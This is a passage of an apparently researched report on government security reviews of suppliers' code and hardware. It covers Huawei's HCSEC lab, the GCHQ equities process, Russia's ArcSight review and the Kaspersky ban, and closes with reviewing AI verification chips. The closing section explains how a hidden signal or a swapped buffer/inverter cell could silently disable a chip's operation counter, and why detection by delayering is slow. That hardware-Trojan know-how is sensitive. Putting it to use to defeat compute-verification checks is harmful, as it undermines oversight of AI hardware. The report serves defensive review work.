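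Giving reviewers access to designs caused little trouble at HCSEC because the reviewers were Huawei's own employees. Security flaws were a greater worry because both Chinese and British intelligence services could have exploited them.

### Who learned of Huawei's flaws first

From 2012, HCSEC told NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei about flaws at the same time, which guarded against misuse by either Britain or China. If Huawei had heard first, Chinese intelligence might have learned of a flaw while British networks were still exposed. If NCSC had heard first, GCHQ would have had time to use the flaw against Huawei's customers abroad.

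The three reports that Huawei received early in 2019 would probably have been of little use to a spy, because they concerned low-impact problems.

HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details of a flaw "of national significance", so that Britain had time to assess and reduce the danger. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this happened in 2019, but did not identify the flaw or say how long the delay lasted. It may have been one of that year's critical flaws in fixed-access equipment. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* said Huawei's equipment was repaired before anyone could exploit the flaw. The Board said only that NCSC knew of no attack in Britain that exploited the flaw.

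There is a good case for the delay. Huawei had to write the repair, but once its headquarters knew about the flaw, the Chinese government might too. That has become more likely since September 2021, when new rules began requiring makers of network products in China to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. If HCSEC still tells Huawei everything it finds, the ministry probably learns of it soon afterwards. The rules took effect after the Oversight Board's last published report, so the public does not know whether HCSEC changed its practice.

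But during a delay, GCHQ, which carries out hacking operations, knows of a way into Huawei's equipment, while phone companies outside Britain that use the same equipment do not. There is no public evidence that GCHQ ever exploited this. The auditors' published findings on reporting cover only whether Huawei saw reports too early, and do not show whether anyone checked for findings that reached NCSC but never reached Huawei.

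### How Britain decides whether to reveal a flaw

GCHQ keeps some flaws secret. In November 2018 NCSC said that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find" and published an account of the Equities Process, which officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw. An "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of covert powers, described the procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. Technical experts from the agencies consider the flaw first, followed by a board, usually led by a senior NCSC official, with other departments attending as needed. The board can refer hard cases to an oversight committee chaired by the head of NCSC. The officials start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. To keep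 a flaw secret, they need "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. They review each decision within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

In 2019 Ciaran Martin was head of NCSC, an executive member of GCHQ's board, chair of HCSEC's Oversight Board and chair of the committee at the top of the Equities Process. A supplier might well be alarmed that one person held all these roles. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, NCSC's technical director defended NCSC's place inside GCHQ. He argued that if NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say over what happened to them. This is a good argument for the British public, who benefit if someone argues for defence, but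 it is much less reassuring to a foreign supplier, which has to rely on a debate it cannot observe.

It is not entirely clear how the equities process applies to HCSEC. NCSC said that anything people report to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed" (Townsend, SecurityWeek). Read literally, that covers HCSEC's reports, but NCSC was discussing its scheme for outside researchers. HCSEC's practice of telling Huawei about flaws at the same time was a firmer protection, because GCHQ cannot keep a flaw secret from a company that already knows about it.

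This protection covers only the individual flaws that HCSEC reported. NCSC also learned which mistakes Huawei's programmers tended to make, such as disabling the check in a safe copying function. GCHQ's hackers could use that knowledge to look for similar mistakes in Huawei products that HCSEC had never examined. Any flaws they found would be GCHQ's own discoveries, so the Equities Process would decide whether to disclose them.

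IPCO's inspectors have generally been satisfied with the process. In 2019 they found GCHQ's decisions about individual flaws careful, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ considered the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret and wanted better oversight by ministers. In January 2022 the inspectors found the decisions well reasoned, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*, but asked how the process dealt with flaws found by other public bodies. IPCO's oversight was voluntary until December 2022, when it gained a legal basis. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 account gives the number of flaws GCHQ kept secret.

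SecurityWeek was harsher, calling the process in effect an arbitrary decision by intelligence agencies. That understates the role of other departments, but the article identified a real gap in the process, which does not consider flaws that the United States has shared with Britain.

An agency also has to keep its secrets safe, so a supplier has to trust the agency's record-keeping as well as its intentions. MI5 and GCHQ could not locate a considerable number of laptops, USB sticks and similar devices that might have held classified material, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Most were encrypted or needed a PIN, and nothing suggests that they held details of flaws.

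### Russia's review of ArcSight

The best-known dispute over reviewers' motives concerned ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) program that collects activity records from a network and warns analysts of possible attacks. The American military used it widely, including on a network for classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that the Russian testing company Echelon had reviewed ArcSight's source code in 2016 for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency. The review was part of the certification HPE needed to sell ArcSight to Russian public bodies.

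HPE said that the review took place under close supervision at its own research centre outside Russia, and that no code left the building. It believed these measures kept its products safe. Some security experts replied that anyone who had studied the source code would find flaws far more easily, even without a copy. Six former American intelligence officials were among those who said the review could help Russia find weaknesses that would keep the military from detecting an attack.

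Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC said that laboratories told the developer immediately and then sent a report to a government database. Unlike HCSEC's system, this let the supplier learn of a flaw before the government did. But it protected the Pentagon only if HPE fixed the flaw and the military installed the fix before someone in Russia exploited the flaw.

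HPE said that the reviewers had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", which leaves open whether they found ordinary flaws. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company found vulnerabilities in half the software it reviewed. Echelon declined to discuss the ArcSight review because of its confidentiality agreement with HPE, so the public did not learn the findings, but Markov still had to report flaws to his government.

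Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of an attack the review had made possible. Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that an attacker would first have to get past the military's other defences. The evidence therefore shows that Russia had an opportunity, but not that it used it.

The Pentagon did not know that a contractor for the Russian government had reviewed the source code of ArcSight, a program the American military relied on. HPE had not told the agency that runs the military's networks, and its contracts did not require it to. That agency had not asked to review the code before buying ArcSight, and the military had relied instead on an assessment of HPE's security standards.

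### The companies that agreed and the one that refused

Russian demands for source code had grown since 2014, and companies that refused risked delays or losing approval to sell, according to IBTimes UK. Cisco, IBM, SAP, HPE and McAfee all allowed reviews. In June 2017 Symantec, an American security company, was the only Western technology firm known to have refused publicly, according to Channel Futures' *Symantec Takes Stand Against Russian Source Code Review*.

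In early 2016, Symantec adopted a worldwide policy of refusing any source code review that a government required for market entry. Its chief executive, Greg Clark, told Reuters that the company feared such agreements would compromise the security of its products. Because the policy applied to every government, Symantec did not have to judge each one's motives.

McAfee had let Echelon read its code at a McAfee site in the United States where nobody could copy it. McAfee said it had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem, and that it ended them as part of becoming independent of Intel. Micro Focus, the British company that bought ArcSight in 2017, restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments and required its chief executive to approve them.

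India, like Russia and China, has been linked to such demands. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India had proposed requiring smartphone makers to share their source code with the government, as part of a set of security standards. India's IT ministry denied considering this, though India already requires makers of surveillance cameras to submit source code.

### The American disclosure law

Two weeks after the ArcSight story, Shaheen (2017), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to express deep concern. She asked how the Pentagon managed the risk of using software that foreign governments had examined.

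Congress addressed the problem in the defence act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. Section 1655 bars the Pentagon from using newly bought information technology, cyber security products and weapons systems unless the supplier discloses certain foreign reviews of their code. For software written specially for the Pentagon, the supplier must disclose a review by any foreign government. For other products, such as ArcSight, it must disclose reviews by governments that the defence secretary has listed as cyber threats. The duty covers reviews from up to five years before the act, which includes Echelon's work in 2016.

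The law allows foreign reviews but requires suppliers to disclose them. The Pentagon can then see which products a rival may know well, and demand repairs, limit where it uses those products or look for the same flaws itself. Suppliers also have a reason to refuse reviews, since they might now lose American business if they admit Russian inspectors. However, the Defense Department did not propose the rule that would write these disclosures into its contracts until November 2024, more than six years after the act.

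### What the rules of the room can prevent

Suppliers rely on a few common protections, including Kaspersky's read-only access. These protections work much better against design theft than against the misuse of flaws.

| Protection | Effect on stolen designs | Effect on misused flaws |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | Stops reviewers taking the code in bulk | Very little, because a flaw is short enough to remember |
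| Only the supplier's machines | Stops reviewers carrying code out on their own devices | Makes flaws harder to find, for honest reviewers too |
| Supervised notes | Catches copied code and diagrams | Catches a plain description of a flaw, but not a harmless-looking reminder |
| Limited output, such as "pass" or "fail" | Keeps design details out of the report | Hides flaws from the report's readers, but not from the reviewer |

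A reviewer who has spotted the missing length check could write "64?" in a notebook without giving a supervisor much reason to object, and would still remember the number if the supervisor confiscated the notebook.

The protections also make reviews less useful. A rule limiting reviewers to the supplier's machines might have prevented HCSEC's analysts from using the scanning tools they depended on. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" would have left British phone companies without the details they needed to protect their networks. HCSEC instead let its staff use powerful tools and write detailed reports, and relied on vetted people working in a secure building.

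Reviewers remember the flaws they find, and the best remedy is to repair those flaws promptly. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that in 2020 Huawei repaired every flaw HCSEC reported, which made those flaws useless against any phone company that had installed the repairs. But a supplier can repair only the flaws it knows about, and a dishonest reviewer could report nine, conceal a tenth, and still appear thorough.

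If each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any given flaw, a second, independent reviewer has an 80% chance of finding one that the first concealed. The supplier can then repair the flaw even if it never learns that the first reviewer hid it. However, the supplier has to let another outsider read its code, and that person could also keep a flaw secret.

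## What governments decided after the reviews

Britain kept using Huawei's equipment for two years after the Oversight Board lowered its verdict to "limited assurance". It ordered the equipment removed from its 5G networks only when American sanctions threatened to make the reviews impossible. Kaspersky lost its American government customers before it opened its first transparency centre. When American officials banned sales of its software in 2024, their published reasons did not include anything a visitor had found in its code.

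### The limits of January 2020

On 28 January 2020 the NCSC published advice on "high risk vendors", suppliers whose home country, market position or engineering made them more dangerous to Britain than others. NCSC (2020) put Huawei in this group because it had a large share of the British market, Chinese law could oblige it to act against Britain, and the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain. It also judged Huawei's engineering poor, citing the Oversight Board's reports of 2018 and 2019.

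The NCSC advised phone companies to keep such suppliers out of the network's core, which runs its critical functions and stores its most sensitive data. Elsewhere in 5G and full-fibre networks, it recommended a limit of 35%. A company with 6,000 large 5G sites could therefore use Huawei equipment at up to 2,100 of them. The NCSC chose the figure to balance the danger from Huawei against the danger of relying on too few suppliers, since only Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei sold mobile access equipment in Britain on a large scale.

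Phone companies were also to use a high-risk supplier only if NCSC had designed and was overseeing a plan to manage the risk. Huawei was the only supplier with such a plan, and HCSEC was a fundamental part of it. HCSEC's two years of highly critical reports had helped to limit Huawei's sales, but its work was also one of the conditions for allowing those sales.

### How sanctions undermined the reviews

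The first American sanctions on Huawei, in May 2019, did less damage than they might have because they mostly covered equipment with more than 25% American content and Huawei had stockpiled parts. Huawei also replaced many American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. NCSC initially thought it could manage the extra work of checking the altered products, although this required more hardware analysis, as the Oversight Board warned.

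On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that Huawei had helped to design, including those from HiSilicon. Suppliers now needed an American licence to deliver these chips if the production equipment relied on controlled American technology. The amount of American content in the chips no longer mattered. NCSC concluded that no manufacturer could lawfully supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed, because chipmaking tools so commonly used American technology.

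Because HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, the rule meant the laboratory could no longer receive the affected equipment or the accompanying designs and binaries. NCSC said that Britain's plan for managing the risk was "not viable" while this lasted. Moving HCSEC to a new company in November 2020 dealt with that problem, but it could not make Huawei's future products easier to assess.

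NCSC considered the possibility that Huawei would buy general-purpose chips from other companies and redesign its products around them. NCSC thought this was "fraught with risk" and, given Huawei's record in software, had no confidence that the company could do so safely. The United States could also extend the sanctions to those chips.

Alternatively, Huawei could try to build its products without American technology, which NCSC expected would normally take decades. The equipment would then be made with "unknown and untested tools". Chip design tools carry the same risk as compilers, so HCSEC would have had to examine them as well as the products. It had about 40 staff, and security specialists were scarce. NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely challenging and "may be impossible".

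HCSEC's findings did influence this judgement. NCSC might have been more optimistic about a hurried redesign if Huawei's engineering record had been good. But Huawei's flaws had been public for two years, and NCSC had thought them manageable in January. The new problem in May was that NCSC might no longer be able to manage them.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

On 14 July 2020 the UK's National Security Council, chaired by the prime minister, banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* presents the decision as a response to US sanctions. The trade site Telecoms.com agreed in *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020) that the sanctions were the only apparent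 reason for such a drastic change.

Ministers went further than NCSC's published analysis. NCSC had recommended that phone companies stop using 5G equipment that Huawei redesigned because of the sanctions, but was willing to keep managing the risks of older equipment. It had considered removing Huawei completely from mobile and fixed networks, and concluded that the dangers "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment. But it was mainly worried about a rushed replacement, and ministers limited the removal order to 5G and allowed more than seven years for it. In the press release, the government also went beyond NCSC's wording by describing it as impossible to guarantee the security of future Huawei equipment.

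The sanctions therefore explain the ban on purchases better than they explain the removal. Pressure from Parliament and Washington may also have influenced ministers, but the published documents don't show how much.

The UK treated full-fibre broadband more leniently because Nokia was the only other established supplier. NCSC said that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended excluding Huawei there too. Instead, it advised a short transition while other suppliers grew. It planned to concentrate HCSEC's work on the new fibre equipment, but did not promise that the laboratory would succeed.

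### Putting the ban into law

The UK's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* lets a minister designate a supplier if the minister considers this necessary for national security. The minister can then issue directions that legally restrict how phone companies use that supplier's products. Before the Act, phone companies had followed NCSC's advice voluntarily.

The UK government consulted Huawei and 35 phone and network companies in early 2022. Huawei denied that it was a threat. It argued that the government could not show its products were worse than its competitors', that its products received more scrutiny than theirs, and that any new rules should apply to the whole industry. Ministers replied in *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) that Huawei's combined risks significantly exceeded those of other suppliers and that uniform rules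 could not manage them. They did not publish a comparison of code quality, so they did not really answer Huawei's argument about product quality.

The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, which digital secretary Michelle Donelan signed on 12 October 2022, is the clearest evidence that review results affected policy. In the notice, the government cited all four of the Oversight Board's reports from 2018 to 2021, and quoted two of them, to show that poor engineering created a real risk of attack or widespread failure. It also relied on China's record of cyber attacks, Chinese intelligence law, the sanctions and the danger of becoming dependent on Huawei.

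A direction to the 35 companies followed, with these main deadlines:

| From or after | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | No use of Huawei 5G equipment bought after 2020, and no new installation except to maintain existing equipment |
| 31 July 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of 5G access networks |
| 31 October 2023 | Huawei limited to 35% of full-fibre access networks |
| 31 December 2023 | No Huawei equipment performing core functions |
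| 31 December 2025 | No Huawei high-speed transmission equipment in core networks |
| 31 December 2027 | No Huawei equipment or services in 5G networks |

The UK government had wanted Huawei out of the network core by January 2023, but it extended the deadline by 11 months after some companies warned that rushing would disrupt service for millions of customers. It set the end of 2027 as the deadline for removing Huawei from 5G, partly because it expected better alternatives by then and thought good spare parts from before the sanctions would run out.

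The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* also gave HCSEC's work legal force. Phone companies had previously been free to ignore the laboratory. From April 2023, they could not use any remaining Huawei equipment, or install updates to it, until someone had evaluated the security risk, which the government expected HCSEC to do. They also had to be reasonably satisfied that the equipment was at least comparable in quality and security to other suppliers' products. Without similar reviews of those products, phone companies would probably struggle to make that comparison with much confidence.

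The direction limits Huawei equipment in full-fibre networks but sets no date for removing it completely, so Britain may still need someone to review Huawei's products after 2027.

### How far removal had got by 2026

By October 2024 the only deadlines remaining were the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, according to Bryant, then the telecoms minister. In March 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain was on track to meet the 2027 deadline. An opposition MP, Ben Spencer, said he understood that BT had missed some earlier deadlines and asked whether the government would fine it. Bryant declined to discuss individual companies.

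The debate on the *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) also revealed a gap in enforcement. Fines depended on a company's turnover, but more than two years after the direction, no rules yet defined turnover for this purpose. The order was meant to supply those rules.

In April 2026 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, replied to a request for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies, saying it did not hold one (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom collects information on compliance and reports it to the technology secretary, who decides whether a company has broken the rules. On the day of Ofcom's reply, a minister described the legal regime and its penalties to Parliament but gave no figures for progress (Parallel Parliament, *Telecommunications*, 2026). The public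 therefore could not check how much Huawei equipment remained, or whether companies had met the deadline at the end of 2025.

### The measures against Kaspersky

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress then banned their use throughout the federal government, according to WTTL's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist*. In March 2022 the Federal Communications Commission added the company to its list of national security threats. Kaspersky had offered its code for inspection in response to the first ban, so the reviews could have influenced only the later decisions.

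In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software and recommended replacing it, but did not ban it. The office argued that a Russian company might carry out attacks itself, be forced to do so, or be used for them without its knowledge. Kaspersky replied that the decision was political and was not based on a technical assessment of its products.

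The American sales ban followed an investigation of nearly three years. The Justice Department referred the case to the Commerce Department in August 2021, and Commerce demanded documents from Kaspersky, met its representatives and sent it a provisional decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) rejected both. New sales had to stop on 20 July 2024, and updates for existing customers on 29 September. The ban did not cover training and advice that were purely informational or educational.

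The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, gave these main reasons for rejecting the safeguards:

- **Staffing and operations:** Kaspersky proposed changes to its American business, but employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have had access to the technical systems.
- **Data rules:** The company's leaders could change its internal policies whenever they liked, and engineers could get around them by designing flaws into the source code.
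- **Technical controls:** Safeguards against malicious code would not stop Kaspersky from withholding updates or passing on information about customers' computers.

Kaspersky said after the ban that it had offered to have a trusted third party verify its products. The bureau's published text does not mention outside review of the source code, and its detailed replies to Kaspersky's proposals are in an appendix kept confidential because it contains business information. The public therefore cannot tell why the bureau found the offer inadequate. The bureau objected more generally that no safeguard was "completely effective", a standard that no form of code review could meet.

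Kaspersky's transparency programme even counted slightly against it. The bureau had to show that foreign parties had an interest in the sales before it could act. As part of its evidence, it cited the company's transparency website to show that Kaspersky processed North American customers' data in Switzerland.

### Why inspecting today's code is not enough

Both governments worried about what a supplier might do after a review. Reviewers can establish what a product contains when they examine it, but customers have to accept later updates, and a government with power over the supplier can order it to put something harmful in one.

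Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a product already contains a backdoor and a separate 10% chance that the supplier's government will later order one through an update. The chance of at least one backdoor is then $1 - 0.98 \times 0.90 = 11.8\%$. A very good review of the current version might cut the first risk to 0.5%, but the total would fall only to about 10.5%. If reviewers also checked every update and caught 80% of the backdoors planted in them, the second risk would fall to 2% and the total to about 2.5%.

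Britain's direction is an attempt at that kind of continuous checking. As an exception, phone companies can install emergency patches before HCSEC checks them if the companies reduce the risk as far as they reasonably can and the government agrees to the patches' continued use. Some companies had warned that waiting for HCSEC could delay urgent repairs. Checking every update is therefore possible for network equipment, but it requires staff and causes delays.

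Inspecting each update before release is much less practical for antivirus software. Kaspersky can change its detection rules daily, and holding each change back for inspection would leave customers exposed to new attacks. The software also works at the deepest level of the operating system, with access to everything on the computer. Inspection would not prevent some of the dangers the bureau described, such as the supplier withholding updates.

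Another difficulty is that the law may compel even an honest company to obey its government. The bureau said that Russian law required Kaspersky to help the FSB, Russia's security service, and that Kaspersky did not dispute this. The British government made a similar argument about Huawei, and added that China could give orders to individual employees without the company knowing. Huawei denied that China could compel it to harm Britain. Reviewing source code cannot settle such a dispute, which is about law and political power.

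### Kaspersky's reply that there was no evidence

Kaspersky told the bureau that the proposed ban lacked a sufficient factual basis. In its published reasons, the bureau did not identify a backdoor or a case in which Kaspersky had deliberately harmed an American customer. Most of the bureau's argument concerns what the company could do or be required to do.

This objection is fair against any suggestion that Kaspersky was guilty of something, but much weaker against a decision about future risk. If a government would use a supplier only in a crisis, a review before the crisis would find no wrongdoing. Buyers of critical systems can reasonably act before then, particularly when they have alternatives.

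If being subject to Russian law is enough to rule out a company, as the bureau reasoned, the company can clear itself only by leaving Russia, and inspections are pointless. The same reasoning could also rule out suppliers from many democracies, whose governments can compel them to assist intelligence agencies. NCSC's criteria partly meet this objection because they cover both whether the supplier's home state can influence it and whether that state has offensive capabilities that it might use against Britain. But this makes relations between the supplier's country and the buyer's decisive, and a supplier cannot improve those by opening its code.

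### Whether the reviews failed

The reviews failed to protect the vendors' market access. Huawei had paid for a laboratory partly to reassure foreign governments, but the British government later quoted the laboratory's overseers in its case for restricting the company. Kaspersky opened transparency centres around the world and still lost the American market.

But Britain had set up HCSEC to manage the risk of equipment it was already using, and the laboratory did much better at that. Its staff found flaws that phone companies could then repair. Its work also gave NCSC enough knowledge to judge which equipment could stay and which future products it could not vouch for. Without that knowledge, a government might have removed Huawei earlier, but it might also have left the same flaws unrepaired during the removal.

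The decade of reviews probably also did harm by letting Britain become more dependent on Huawei. By July 2019 the company had an estimated 44% of Britain's full-fibre access network and 35% of its mobile access network. The Oversight Board's early assurances gave ministers and phone companies a reason to tolerate that growth, and the resulting dependence made it too dangerous to remove the equipment quickly. If the limits of 2020 had come with the first reviews in 2010, Britain would have had much less equipment to replace after the sanctions.

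There is far less evidence that Kaspersky's centres helped governments manage risk, and no sign that the United States relied on them when it decided on its ban. Some governments may have used visits to the centres to decide where the software was safe to install, but none is known to have said so.

Huawei's experience may well lead other suppliers to avoid a laboratory like HCSEC. The laboratory gave the British government years of evidence to use against Huawei, while Huawei's competitors escaped similar publicity.

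## Reviewing a chip instead of a program

Reviewers can rebuild a program from its source code, but rebuilding a modern processor takes a factory that costs billions of dollars. Chip reviewers therefore have to work backwards from the finished product, and the most reliable way to look inside a chip destroys it.

The example here is the operation counter in an AI verification chip, which a secret signal might be able to pause.

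### From design code to silicon

Engineers write the counter in a hardware description language, which looks much like ordinary source code. One line might make the counter add one whenever the chip completes an operation. Design software translates this code into a netlist, which lists the circuit elements and the connections between them. Most of the elements are standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a library. Two of the simplest are the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and the buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

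Other software then decides where each cell goes and how the wires run. This produces the layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. The factory turns the layout into masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and uses light to print the patterns onto silicon. Most designers do not own an advanced factory, so they send their layouts to another company, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*.

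| Stage | What a reviewer needs to see | What someone could change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | All of it, including blocks licensed from other companies | The design software, or an engineer running it, could add circuits that are not in the code |
| Netlist | The full list, and what each cell in the library does | Engineers add test circuits and late fixes while arranging the cells, and could add something else |
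| Layout | The complete drawing, including the inside of each cell | A hacker could alter the file on its way to the factory, or an employee could do so there |
| Masks | The plates, or the factory's records of them | The factory could use other masks or change how it treats the silicon |
| Finished chip | Chips picked at random from those delivered | Someone could swap chips in transit or add a component to the package |

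It would be hard for one person to change the masks in secret. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally know of such a change, because it needs several layers of approval. This is much less reassuring if the factory's managers are acting on a government's orders.

### Four tasks for a reviewer

Baker and colleagues divide the work of securing any verification technology into four tasks. For a chip, they come to this:

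1. Disclose the design. The supplier can publish it, build it from open-source parts or show it to reviewers on terms that protect its secrets.
2. Confirm that the disclosed design is authentic. Reviewers can take apart a random sample of chips, watch the factory make them, or do both.
3. Test the design for flaws. The methods include ordinary test cases, hired attackers and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.
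4. Repair what the tests find, or stop relying on it.

Baker and colleagues say disclosure may harm the designer less than it seems to, because thieves have reportedly already taken many of the secrets of leading AI chips. A designer could fairly reply that losing secrets to one thief does less harm than losing them to every competitor.

A chip differs from a program most in how it can be repaired. Huawei could fix the flaws that HCSEC reported by sending out new software, but a chip's circuits cannot be changed after manufacture. Users of a flawed chip can stop using it, cancel the digital keys that make other parties trust it, or check compliance in some other way. Replacing it could mean replacing millions of expensive processors. Review would therefore be much more useful before production starts, when a flaw can still be corrected by editing a design file.

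### Why a dishonest designer is the harder case

Much of the research on tampered chips assumes that the designer is honest and the factory may not be. The layout then serves as a trusted reference, and any difference between it and the chip is suspicious.

A dishonest designer can put the secret pause signal into the design code, so that the netlist, the layout and the chip all contain it and all match. Rival states would face this problem whenever the designer was based in one of them. Reviewers then have to understand the design as well as check that the chip matches it, and a few cells among billions could be enough to hide the signal.

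Reviewers also can't take the designer's word for a chip's performance. If the data sheet lists 1,000 operations per clock cycle and the chip performs 2,000, an estimate based on the data sheet will miss half of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, or scanning the circuits to work out the true figure. Cryptographic keys raise a similar problem, because the designer normally controls them.

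### Matching silicon to layout, and layout to netlist

Reviewers who have the disclosed files need to show that the silicon has the shapes drawn in the layout, and that those shapes make up the circuit in the netlist, with nothing added.

The layout-to-netlist match is probably the easier of the two. Software recognises each cell in the drawing, follows the wires between cells and writes out the connections, a process called circuit extraction. It then compares the result with the declared netlist. Designers already run this comparison on their own layouts before manufacture, so the tools exist. But Baker and colleagues warn that reviewers must also look for analogue additions. For example, a component that slowly stores charge until it trips a switch would not look like any cell in the library.

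Reviewers could more simply rerun the design software and check for the same layout, much as they rebuild a program, but this often fails with chips. The software has to find good positions for a vast number of cells, and it splits the search among many computers, so small differences in timing can lead to a different layout. One run might put the counter near the left edge and the next might put it near the right edge. Both layouts would be correct, but nearly all the wires would differ. Baker and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud business as saying that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, so repeating the run would also be expensive. A repeat run would also reproduce any backdoor that rigged software had inserted.

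The netlist still has to match the human-readable design code. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed checking a scanned layout all the way back to that code as an unsolved research problem.

### Taking a chip apart

Matching a chip's silicon to its layout usually means delayering the chip, that is, removing its layers one at a time and photographing each. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware.

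Reviewers first dissolve a plastic package with acid, or mill away the metal lid that covers some advanced chips. They often cut one chip straight through to learn the thickness and material of each layer. They then strip other copies layer by layer, by etching, polishing or bombarding the surface with ions. They must keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, since going too far damages the next layer.

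A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers, and marks wires, cells and vias (vertical connections between layers). If the reviewers have no layout to compare the images with, they have to extract a netlist from them.

Every step adds errors. Dirt can hide a cell, and two thin wires close together can look like one, which gives the netlist a short circuit that is not in the chip. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that people will still have to correct the software's output, and that perfect results need several copies of the same chip. They could reproduce the key results of only seven of 30 published tools and datasets, which is a reason for some caution about the success rates reported in this literature.

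Published work also lags well behind manufacturing. Only four of the papers dealt with chips from the 22-nanometre generation (introduced around 2012) or later, and none dealt with the transistor type that manufacturers introduced around 2022. Government laboratories may be far ahead, because they can afford the equipment and have good reasons to keep its capabilities secret.

### Forty altered cells among 3.4 million

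*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of silicon-to-layout matching. The test used four real chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team secretly changed ten cells in each chip's layout file. A second team had to find the mismatches without knowing what to look for or where.

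In four of the ten places, the chip had a working cell where the altered file had only filler, the padding between cells. In the other six, the chip's working cell was different from the one in the file. The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Their software then compared every cell with the file.

| Chip generation | Cells compared | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
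|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the newest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, which is few among 3.4 million cells, but someone has to look at each one. Dust or debris on the chips caused 161 of them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes Puschner as saying the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", and suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for chips would improve the results.

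That seems fair for the problem the team studied, which was tampering by a factory or in transit. The method examined only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a wire rerouted higher up. It also could not have detected a backdoor that the designer had put in the layout.

Photographing a large processor this way would be very slow. The 28-nanometre test covered just under one square millimetre in 36 hours. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer, and the H100's finer features would make the work slower still. A security block of five square millimetres would take about eight days per layer.

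Baker and colleagues propose scanning only such blocks, and spreading the work across more equipment. Since modern chips have up to 100 layers, reviewers could also grind each of 100 copies down to a different layer and photograph them all at once. This would save time but use up far more chips.

### Cells that look alike

Better microscopes will not solve the whole problem, because results also depend on the software that analyses the images. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with software that compares the exact positions of the vias in each cell. It caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original team had missed, and cut the false alarms for this kind of change at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres it did much worse, with more than 5,000 false alarms compared with six in the original analysis, because it misidentified bright spots in the images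 as vias.

The original team had chosen its replacements at random. To find what a skilled attacker would choose, Dorschel and colleagues searched each library for cells that do different things but look the same from the back. At 28 nanometres they found five pairs with identical vias, four of them a buffer and an inverter. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The pairs are often opposites, which helps an attacker. Suppose a buffer carries the signal that turns on the verification chip's counter. If someone replaces it with an inverter, the counter will run only when it should be idle.

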